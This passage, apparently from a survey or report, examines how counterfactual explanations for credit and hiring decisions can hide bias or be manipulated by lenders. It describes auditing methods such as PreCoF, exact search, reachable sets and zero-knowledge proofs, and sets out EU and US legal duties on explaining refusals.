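Banning protected attributes from explanations spares applicants useless advice but hides direct evidence of discrimination. Requiring realistic counterfactuals can hide bias too. Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023) imagine a hiring data set in which all the men are tall and all the women are short. A search limited to realistic records would never return the explanation that a woman would have been hired if she were taller, even if the model favoured tall people. Their method, PreCoF, therefore allows changes that are impossible or unrealistic.

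To find explicit bias, it changes only the protected attribute of each rejected person and counts how many decisions change. To find bias through proxies, it trains a new model without the protected attribute. It then changes each remaining feature on its own, trying a fixed set of typical values, and records whether any of them leads to approval. For each feature $j$, it calculates

$$\text{PreCoF}(j)=\text{CoF}(j,s)-\text{CoF}(j,ns)$$

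$\text{CoF}(j,s)$ is the share of rejected people in the protected group who could get approved by changing feature $j$ alone, and $\text{CoF}(j,ns)$ is the same share for rejected people outside the group. The feature with the highest score most distinguishes the protected group's explanations.

This is more informative than looking for features that correlate with sex, as a small example shows. A model predicts that pupils will fail if they attend School 2 or have a low IQ. It predicts that four girls and three boys will fail. Moving to School 1 would change the prediction to a pass for all four girls but only one of the boys, so school scores 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Hobby is more closely related to sex than school is, but it scores zero because the model does not use it.

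The researchers tested PreCoF with random forests on five data sets. In the table, explicit bias is the number of people whose outcome would improve if only their protected attribute changed. The last column shows the percentage-point difference between the groups in favourable predictions for three models: one with the protected attribute, one without it, and one that also leaves out the feature PreCoF identified.

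| Data (protected group) | Explicit bias against the protected group / others | Feature with the highest PreCoF | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income (women) | 13 / 1 | Marital status | 17.0 / 17.1 / 16.8 |
| Youth reoffending in Catalonia (foreigners) | 7 / 0 | National group | 17.5 / 11.9 / 1.0 |
| Communities and Crime (black communities) | 0 / 0 | Share of children born to parents who never married | 4.5 / 3.5 / 3.5 |
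| Student performance (girls) | 0 / 3 | School | 4.3 / 11.5 / 6.6 |
| Law school (non-white students) | 45 / 3 | LSAT score | 15.9 / 14.3 / 7.5 |

The 11.9 for Catalonia may be a mistake, because the two rates published beside it differ by only 6.0 points.

Removing the protected attribute did little for women in the Adult data and made the difference much larger for girls in the student data. The girls had better grades on average than the boys, but more of them attended the school with lower grades. Without information about sex, the model could no longer offset that disadvantage. The model that used sex was explicitly biased against boys, while the bias through school was against girls, so an audit that checked only one kind of bias would have reached the wrong conclusion.

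A high score does not prove that a feature is an unfair proxy. National group clearly reveals who is a foreigner, but whether a law school should rely on LSAT scores is a policy question. Goethals and colleagues intend PreCoF to start discussion of such questions rather than settle them.

The method has two main weaknesses. It needs enough rejected people in both groups, so the researchers left out the German Credit dataset. It also changes only one feature at a time when looking for proxies. If the protected group is further from approval, single changes will rarely help its members, and the features that hold them back may get low scores. In data on reoffending from the COMPAS risk assessment tool, every feature appeared more often in explanations for people who were not African American, because those people were closer to a favourable prediction.

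*Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (2023) proposes a test that can detect combinations of features that together indicate a person's sex. It trains a second model to predict sex from the other features, then applies it to each rejected person's counterfactual. If the second model often classifies rejected women's counterfactuals as men's, the original model may favor traits associated with men. The result depends on how well the second model predicts sex and on which counterfactuals the search returns.

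PreCoF avoids the second problem because it checks every feature and doesn't let the provider choose which explanations to report. But it examines the model, so it would not detect a provider that used a fair model and sent women worse letters. An auditor with the letters could count features in the same way. In the example with equal distances, debt appears in 80% of group A's letters and 20% of group B's, a difference of 60 percentage points that the recourse gap does not show.

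## Defences, audits and legal duties

Every known defence protects only some of the steps between the training data and the letter a lender sends. For example, an auditor who counts the features mentioned in those letters can catch a provider that sends women worse advice, but cannot tell from this whether the model was poisoned.

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the procedure in advance | Rerunning the search, switching methods, naming a ranking afterwards | A bad procedure chosen at the start |
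| Exact search | Models trained to mislead the search | A skewed distance scale, locked features, poisoned data |
| Listing every reachable record | Claims that no better option exists | A skewed list of permitted actions |
| Plausibility constraints | Absurd or impossible advice | Plausible but irrelevant advice, bias through proxies |
| Screening the training data | Crude false records | False records that look ordinary |
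| A published, readable model | False reasons, hidden options | Bad rules, poisoned data |
| Direct testing | Open use of a protected attribute | Proxies, unequal letters |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Swapped models, miscalculated explanations | A bad procedure, model or data set |
| Robust counterfactuals | Advice that fails after an ordinary model update | Poisoning before the advice goes out |

### Settling the procedure in advance

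A provider that has already published its explanation settings cannot pick them to suit each case. These settings include the search method, the distance scale, the features the search may change, the random seed and the ranking. Hinns and colleagues recommend publishing them beforehand because later checks rarely prove cherry-picking.

A provider that wants to keep its settings private can publish a commitment, a short code computed from the settings file. The code reveals nothing about the file, and nobody can feasibly produce a different file with the same code. A regulator who later receives the file can recompute the code and check whether the provider changed the settings.

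The provider has to commit to the seed before the application arrives. Otherwise it can rerun the search until it finds a convenient answer, and then commit to the seed that produced it.

A fixed procedure can still be bad, as a search with a phone MAD of 12 months would be in the constructed loan example. But if the setting is public, a regulator or journalist can at least challenge it.

### Searches that cannot miss an answer

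An exact search guarantees that no valid counterfactual lies closer than the one it returns, up to a chosen precision. MACE, which Karimi and colleagues introduced in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019), does this by turning the search into a series of yes-or-no questions. According to the survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), it writes the model, the distance function and any limits on the advice as logical formulas. It then gives them to a solver, a program that works out whether all the formulas can be true at once:

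$$\phi_{\text{approved}}(x')\;\wedge\;\phi_{d(x,x')\le\epsilon}(x')\;\wedge\;\phi_{\text{limits}}(x')$$

In words, is there a record $x'$ that the model approves, that lies within distance $\epsilon$ of the applicant, and that respects the limits?

In the loan example, saving 5,000 euros more gets the loan approved at a cost of 2.5, so the search can start with the range from 0 to 2.5 and keep halving it. The solver would find no approved record within 1.25, 1.875 or 2.19, but it would find one within 2.34. After these four checks, the lowest cost must lie between 2.19 and 2.34, and further checks would narrow it to 2.22. An auditor who stops early still has a proof that no approved record has a cost below 2.19, which a hill-climbing search cannot provide.

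In Karimi and colleagues' tests, MACE found a counterfactual for every person and always found closer ones than the methods they compared it with, but it took longer. They consider the extra time worthwhile at least for decision trees, random forests and logistic regression. They don't include neural networks, the models that Slack and colleagues trained to mislead the search. An exact search should expose that attack in principle, but it may be too slow on networks with four layers of 200 units.

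An exact search also leaves the lender free to choose the distance measure. If the lender measures distance in unscaled euros and months, the search will return the phone company answer, with a guarantee that it is the closest one by that measure.

An auditor can also avoid relying on a distance by listing everything a person could do. Kothari and colleagues, in *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023), build a reachable set, which contains every record a person could arrive at through permitted actions. They then check the model's decision on each record:

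$$\text{Recourse}(x,f,R)=\begin{cases}\text{yes} & \text{if the model approves some record in } R\\ \text{no} & \text{if } R \text{ is complete and the model approves none}\\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the loan applicant could repay up to 4,000 euros of debt and save up to 5,000 euros more, both in steps of 1,000, and could stay with the phone company for up to 24 more months. That gives 5 × 6 × 25 = 750 possible records. Thirty of them involve no extra months, and the model would approve 18 of those. An auditor who had these records and the model's decisions would know that a letter mentioning only the phone company had left out 18 ways to get the loan without staying longer with that company.

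The method works with any type of model because it needs only the model's decisions. The auditor can also reuse a set when the lender updates its model. But the sets grow quickly, and twenty features with five possible values each give about 95 trillion records. Kothari and colleagues therefore start with part of the set. If the model approves any record in that part, the person has recourse. If it approves none, they withhold judgment, and they build the full set only for these undecided cases.

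Someone still has to decide which actions to permit. If a provider declared debt and savings unchangeable, changing phone company would be the only permitted action left, and the check would confirm that the applicant had no other option.

### Plausible advice, clean data and readable rules

Plausibility constraints keep the advice close to the records of real people whom the model approves. They would have ruled out the law student's impossible grade-point average of 8.4, but not advice to stay with a phone company, which many approved borrowers have done. The constraints can also hide bias through proxies.

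Developers can also make plausibility part of the model's training. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) generates counterfactuals while the model is learning and penalises the model when they look unlike real examples of the favourable outcome. It also uses half-finished counterfactuals to train the model to resist small, misleading changes to a record. In the paper's experiments, the implausibility of counterfactuals fell by up to 90%. When the search could not change certain features, the size of the change needed to reach a valid counterfactual fell by 19% on average.

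The developer must list the features that people cannot change, and training then makes the model less sensitive to them. This helps applicants if the list contains age. If a dishonest lender listed debt and savings instead, the same training could push the model to rely on months with the phone company. The experiments did not test this misuse, but the lender would need no more control than the attackers had in Slack and colleagues' study.

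Screening training data with standard outlier detectors, the obvious defence against poisoning, found fewer false records than random guessing did. A lender that buys repayment data could instead retrain its model several times, leaving out a different supplier's records each time, and compare how much applicants would have to change to be approved. If leaving out one supplier greatly reduced the required change, that would justify an investigation, though the supplier might simply cover riskier borrowers.

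Simple models make many of these checks easier. *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines* (2026) points out that decision trees and rule lists have a visible internal structure, so a person can connect the advice to the conditions that led to the decision. If the lender in the loan example published its three weights and its cutoff, applicants could work out every option and see that the model rewards loyalty to a phone company. Bea, whom a lender refused because she was over 60 and owed more than 6,000 euros, could read the age rule directly.

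Publishing a readable model works only if the lender actually uses that model. A readable model can also learn a bad rule from poisoned data. Lenders who regard their models as trade secrets will resist publishing them.

### Changing only the protected attribute

The most direct test for discrimination is to submit the same record twice, changing only the protected attribute, and compare the decisions, as PreCoF does to find explicit bias. If a model adds points for being a man, an auditor with access to it would soon find this out. A woman who has been refused cannot easily run the test herself, because she would have to submit a false application.

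A test that switches only the recorded sex of each applicant misses proxies because it leaves them unchanged. Suppose a lender's model does not use sex but rejects anyone who has spent more than a year out of work, which applies to 30 of 100 women and 5 of 100 men. It approves everyone else, which is 70% of the women and 95% of the men. Switching the sex on all 200 records would change no decisions, because everyone's work history would stay the same.

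An auditor can also change the suspected proxy. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes an audit that neutralises proxies for protected attributes in an applicant's record and checks whether the score changes. The auditor only has to be able to submit records, and needs neither a causal model nor an agreed measure of which applicants count as similar. In the example, removing the career breaks would reverse all 35 refusals.

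The auditor first has to suspect the right proxies, though, and could miss a combination of harmless-looking features. A changed decision also shows only that the model used the career break, not whether it should have done so.

Both tests examine decisions, so a model that decides fairly would pass even if its letters gave unfair advice. To test the letters, an auditor could submit pairs of refused applications that differ only in sex and compare the advice. If the search for advice is random, the two letters might differ by chance, so this works best when the provider has fixed the random seed. The provider must also be unable to recognise the test applications, or it could treat them better than real ones.

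### How many explanations an audit needs

Applicants who pool their letters may hope to check the explanations without seeing the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, prove limits on this kind of audit. They study explanations that describe the model's behaviour in a region around each person. Each explanation consists of a region $R_x$ and a simple rule $g_x$ that should match the model there, such as "the model refuses everyone in this region". The rule's error is the share of people in the region for whom it is wrong:

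$$L(x)=\Pr\bigl[g_x(x')\ne f(x')\;\big|\;x'\in R_x\bigr]$$

The auditor receives a random sample of people with their decisions and explanations, and tries to estimate how many explanations have an error above some limit $\gamma$. To check an explanation, the auditor needs other people from the sample who fall in the region it covers. The most important number is therefore the locality $\lambda$, the smallest share of the population that any region contains. If $\lambda$ is one in a thousand, only about ten people in a sample of 10,000 will fall in the smallest region.

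Their lower bound makes this precise. For any auditor and almost any population, there is a combination of model and explanations for which the auditor is wrong at least a third of the time with a sample of size

$$n\;\le\;\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the larger of the auditor's two error tolerances, one for the limit $\gamma$ and one for the final estimate, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. A matching method succeeds with a sample of roughly

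$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\epsilon_1^2}$$

where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are those two tolerances. In both formulas, halving the size of the regions roughly doubles the number of people the auditor needs.

The region an explanation covers can be extremely small when a model has many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a population on three nested spheres, with the middle sphere in one class and the other two in the opposite class. For someone on the outer sphere, any explanation that uses a straight boundary within a ball either is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features, that limit is about one person in 1.2 billion.

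Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude from this that groups of users can never guarantee that explanations are trustworthy, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. That conclusion is too pessimistic for credit decisions, because the spheres are an extreme case and the same paper says that Anchors can give auditable explanations for tables with few features.

Their theorems also do not cover counterfactuals. A counterfactual is a claim about a single record, and an auditor who can query the model can check whether it is valid with one query. Checking that it is the nearest one is harder, because that would mean the model refuses everyone in the region closer to the applicant. An auditor who has only a pool of letters faces a similar shortage of people in that region, although a single approved person there would disprove the claim.

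Honest explanations can make other audits easier. In *XAudit*, they greatly reduced the average number of queries needed to audit a model, although the number remained high in the worst cases. *XAudit* leaves audits with incorrect explanations to future work.

Passing such an audit would not rule out manipulation either. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress that explanations can match the model closely and still mislead people, as the phone company's advice does.

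### Proofs that keep the model secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove a statement about secret data to another while revealing nothing else about the data. It could give applicants some of the assurance of an audit without revealing the model. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) use such proofs to show that a bank calculated an explanation correctly.

The bank first publishes a commitment to its model's weights. The explanation settings can be public, or the bank can commit to them too. When a customer submits a record, the bank returns a decision, an explanation and a proof. If the proof passes, the customer knows that the committed model produced the decision and that the bank used the agreed method to explain that same model. The bank therefore cannot invent a new model for each customer, as the bouncer does in Le Merrer and Trédan's attack.

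The proof also covers the random choices. The bank commits to a secret number in advance, the customer sends another, and the sum of the two determines the random samples. Neither side can control the samples alone, so the bank gains nothing by trying many seeds.

*ExpProof* explains decisions with LIME, which samples records around the customer's own and fits a simple linear model to the decisions on them. Repeating the fitting inside a proof would be slow, so the bank instead proves that its linear model is close to the best possible fit.

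Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three data sets about income and credit, with small neural networks and random forests of five or six trees. They also tested BorderLIME, a version that first looks for a nearby record with the opposite decision. The table gives the average results for the neural networks.

| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to create the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
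| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

The customer's part takes little enough computing to run on a phone. A bank that refused 10,000 people a day would need about 195 hours of computing for the LIME proofs, or about eight servers running all day if each created one proof at a time. But the networks had only two layers of 16 units, and larger ones would take longer.

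As of December 2026, there appears to be no published proof system for counterfactual explanations. Proving that a counterfactual is valid should be easier than proving a LIME explanation, because it involves the model's decision on one changed record, while LIME used 300 samples in these tests. BorderLIME already starts with a crude counterfactual search, which moves away from the customer's record in several random directions until the decision changes and keeps the closest result.

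It is harder to prove that no closer counterfactual exists. *Certified but Private* (2026) presents PANDA, a system that can prove a neural network's decision stays the same throughout a region around a record, without revealing the network. If that decision is a refusal, the region contains no counterfactual. In theory, a lender could combine this proof with a proof that its advice works to show, for example, that the advice works at a distance of 2.3 and that nothing works below 2.1. An older system, FairProof, could prove similar claims, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of neurons.

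Even a complete set of such proofs would not show that the agreed procedure was good. A lender could commit to a phone MAD of 12 months, lock debt and savings, and prove that it followed these rules. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot stop an owner from training a biased model to produce innocent-looking explanations. The system also would not reveal that a clerk had added debt to an applicant's file, unless the applicant could check every entry in the record.

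For dishonest training, they recommend a proof that covers the training itself. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides one for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. The proof shows that a committed model came from running the standard training algorithm on a committed data set. This would rule out a secret training objective like the one Slack and colleagues used, but not poisoning, since a model trained correctly on false records would still pass.

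Lenders could also prove facts about whole groups. *ZK-SR117* (2026) describes a way to prove the difference in approval rates between groups, tested on 32,768 rows of American mortgage data from 2022. The researchers split the data into 32 parts, and each proof took less than four seconds. The proven difference was within 0.0029 of the true one. The researchers also propose a way to stop lenders from choosing which rows to include, but have not evaluated the full protocol. A lender that approved groups at equal rates but sent them unequal explanation letters would also pass.

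### Advice that survives a change of model

Developers often train models to resist adversarial examples, tiny changes to an input that flip the decision. This could make it harder for an owner to hide easy recourse behind a small secret change. It can also make honest recourse harder, because small improvements are less likely to change the decision.

In *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) used data on credit, income and bail to measure how adversarial robustness affects recourse. They trained logistic regression models and neural networks to withstand adversarial changes to their inputs of increasing size, up to 0.3, and then searched for recourse. The more robust the model, the larger the changes recourse required. For models trained to withstand adversarial changes above 0.2, the share of valid recourse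 fell to about zero on average.

People may still have had ways to succeed under these models, because the searches had limited resources and a longer search might have found valid answers further away. The theorems in the paper limit how far recourse costs can differ, but do not prove that robust models must raise them. Altmeyer and colleagues' models became more robust while the cost of recourse with protected features fell, so the trade-off may depend on the training method.

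Other researchers keep the model unchanged and look for advice that will still work after the lender updates it. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change*, compared six such methods with two ordinary ones. They generated advice for neural networks on four data sets and tested it on 200 changed versions of each network. The changes included retraining from a new random start, adding or deleting data, flipping labels and altering the network's size.

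The table shows how often a request led to advice that worked at first and still worked after the change. Distance is the average change per feature, measured in MADs. HELOC, a set of applications for home equity credit, is the study's only lending dataset.

| Method | Still worked, HELOC | Still worked, worst of four data sets | Distance, HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's search | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.435 |
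| Nearest approved person | 83.1% | 82.0% | 0.858 |
| APΔS | 93.8% | 53.1% | 0.363 |
| BetaRCE | 97.7% | 97.0% | 0.920 |
| RNCE | 99.2% | 97.9% | 0.948 |
| RobX, balanced setting | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.959 |
| RobX, strict setting | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.367 |

RobX moves the advice towards an approved person around whom the model's decision is stable. On HELOC, its balanced setting nearly doubled the share of advice that remained valid compared with Wachter's search, but required changes more than twice as large. The strict setting required even larger changes and barely increased that share further.

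The guarantee APΔS offers can mislead because it covers only small random changes to a network's weights. On breast cancer data, its advice remained valid 94% of the time after such changes, but only 11% of the time after the researchers retrained the network from a new random start. On average across the data sets, the small changes altered fewer than 1% of the network's predictions, while retraining from a new start altered 4.6%.

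None of the eight kinds of change was an attack. The researchers flipped up to 10% of the training labels at random, whereas Artelt and colleagues' attack puts false refusals exactly where the counterfactuals are. If someone poisons the data before the lender writes its letters, even robust advice will direct people to a goal that is already too far away.

Some methods do plan for an opponent. Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change*, assume that the lender's weights may change in the worst possible way for the applicant, within a fixed limit $\alpha$. They look for the advice with the lowest price in that worst case:

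$$\min_x\;\max_{\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert_p\le\alpha}\;\bigl[\ell(f_\theta(x),1)+\lambda\,\lVert x-x_0\rVert_1\bigr]$$

Here $\theta_0$ are the current weights, $\theta$ the changed ones and $x_0$ the applicant's record. The first term penalises advice that fails under the changed model, and the second penalises large changes to the record. If the limit applies to the total size of the changes to the weights, the worst case puts the whole change on one weight. With $d$ features there are only $2d$ such cases, because each weight can go up or down, and the algorithm solves them one by one.

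For logistic regression and similar models, the algorithm's result is provably the best possible. In one test on German credit data, its average price was 0.85, compared with 1.03 for ROAR, an earlier method. For other models, the algorithm relies on a linear approximation and the guarantee no longer holds. A lender could also change its model by more than the limit.

A lender could protect applicants by promising in writing to judge anyone who followed its advice by the old model for a year. Applicants would then not need to make a larger change in case the model was replaced.

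### What European law requires

Whether a provider may send a true but selective explanation depends partly on the law. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the case about the refused phone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what this right means. It held that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

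The central passage of the judgment, quoted by the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, entitles people to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". According to the summary by the Maltese data protection authority, the IDPC, people must also be able to understand which of their personal data were used in the decision.

A made-up reason clearly fails this test. Bob's letter to Alice would probably fail too if it were the whole explanation, because it does not reveal that his model used her gender. But a lender could list all the data it used, describe the general principles, and then add whichever valid counterfactual it prefers. The court said a counterfactual could be appropriate but set no rule for choosing one, so the phone company advice could appear in a lawful letter.

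Trade secrecy is no longer a complete defence. A company that relies on it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. Either could then find out how the company selected the explanation it gave, which the applicant cannot see.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people seriously affected by decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope, the European leasing federation, notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human takes part. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

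The starting date of the Article 86 right is open to argument. Most of the Act applies from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) reported an agreement to delay them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and the Portuguese law firm VdA describes that date as current law. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX so, read literally, it has applied since August 2026. But the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part, so a lender could argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027.

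The words "main elements" in Article 86 should make it harder for a bank to choose which reasons it discloses. If a bank refuses a 65-year-old mainly because of age, a letter that mentions only debt and income leaves out the main element, even if following its advice would reverse the decision. But Article 86 does not require the bank to offer recourse, or to offer the easiest route if it does.

### What American law requires

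In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. It does not require counterfactuals. Stating that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. Under the official commentary to the regulation, the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The lender must disclose a factor even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant.

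A selective letter therefore breaks the rule if it omits a principal reason. The 65-year-old's bank, for example, could not lawfully cite debt and income and leave out age. But if an irrelevant feature, such as months with a phone company, really were a principal reason for the refusal, the lender would have to say so.

Lenders still have some choice over which reasons count as principal. Under the commentary, they can rank reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with either the average for people who barely qualified or the average for all applicants.

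| Feature | Average of those who barely qualified | Points behind them | Average of all applicants | Points behind them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 7,000 euros | 0.6 | 8,000 euros | 0.3 |
| Savings | 5,000 euros | 0.2 | 5,500 euros | 0.3 |
| Time with the phone company | 14 months | 0.2 | 20 months | 0.5 |

Debt comes first in one comparison and the phone company in the other. A letter about this model could list all three features. But the commentary suggests giving no more than about four reasons, so when a model has dozens of features, the choice of comparison can determine which reasons the applicant sees. The lender also does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, or how much it would need to change.

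The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, applied these rules to algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it said a lender cannot excuse vague reasons by saying its model is too complex to explain. In 2023 it added that a lender cannot just tick the closest item on the bureau's sample form if that item does not reflect the real reason. The bureau began withdrawing guidance on a large scale in May 2025, but the duty to state accurate reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it does not depend on either circular.

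Regulation B also forbids lenders from discriminating by sex, race and certain other characteristics in any aspect of a credit transaction, including their dealings with applicants as well as their decisions. A lender that deliberately sent useful advice to men and useless advice to women would risk breaking this rule, even if every letter was accurate and it approved both groups at the same rate.

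Applicants have less protection against unintended differences in advice, such as the gaps that Cavus and Yardimci found when they changed the search method. Applicants would normally challenge these gaps under disparate impact, the principle that a practice can be unlawful because of its effects on a group. In November 2025 the bureau proposed removing that principle from Regulation B, arguing that the Act does not authorise it. Applicants therefore cannot safely rely on it under federal credit law, although some state laws may still allow such claims. Without it, they would have to prove that the lender meant to treat them differently, and the letters alone rarely show why a lender chose its search method.
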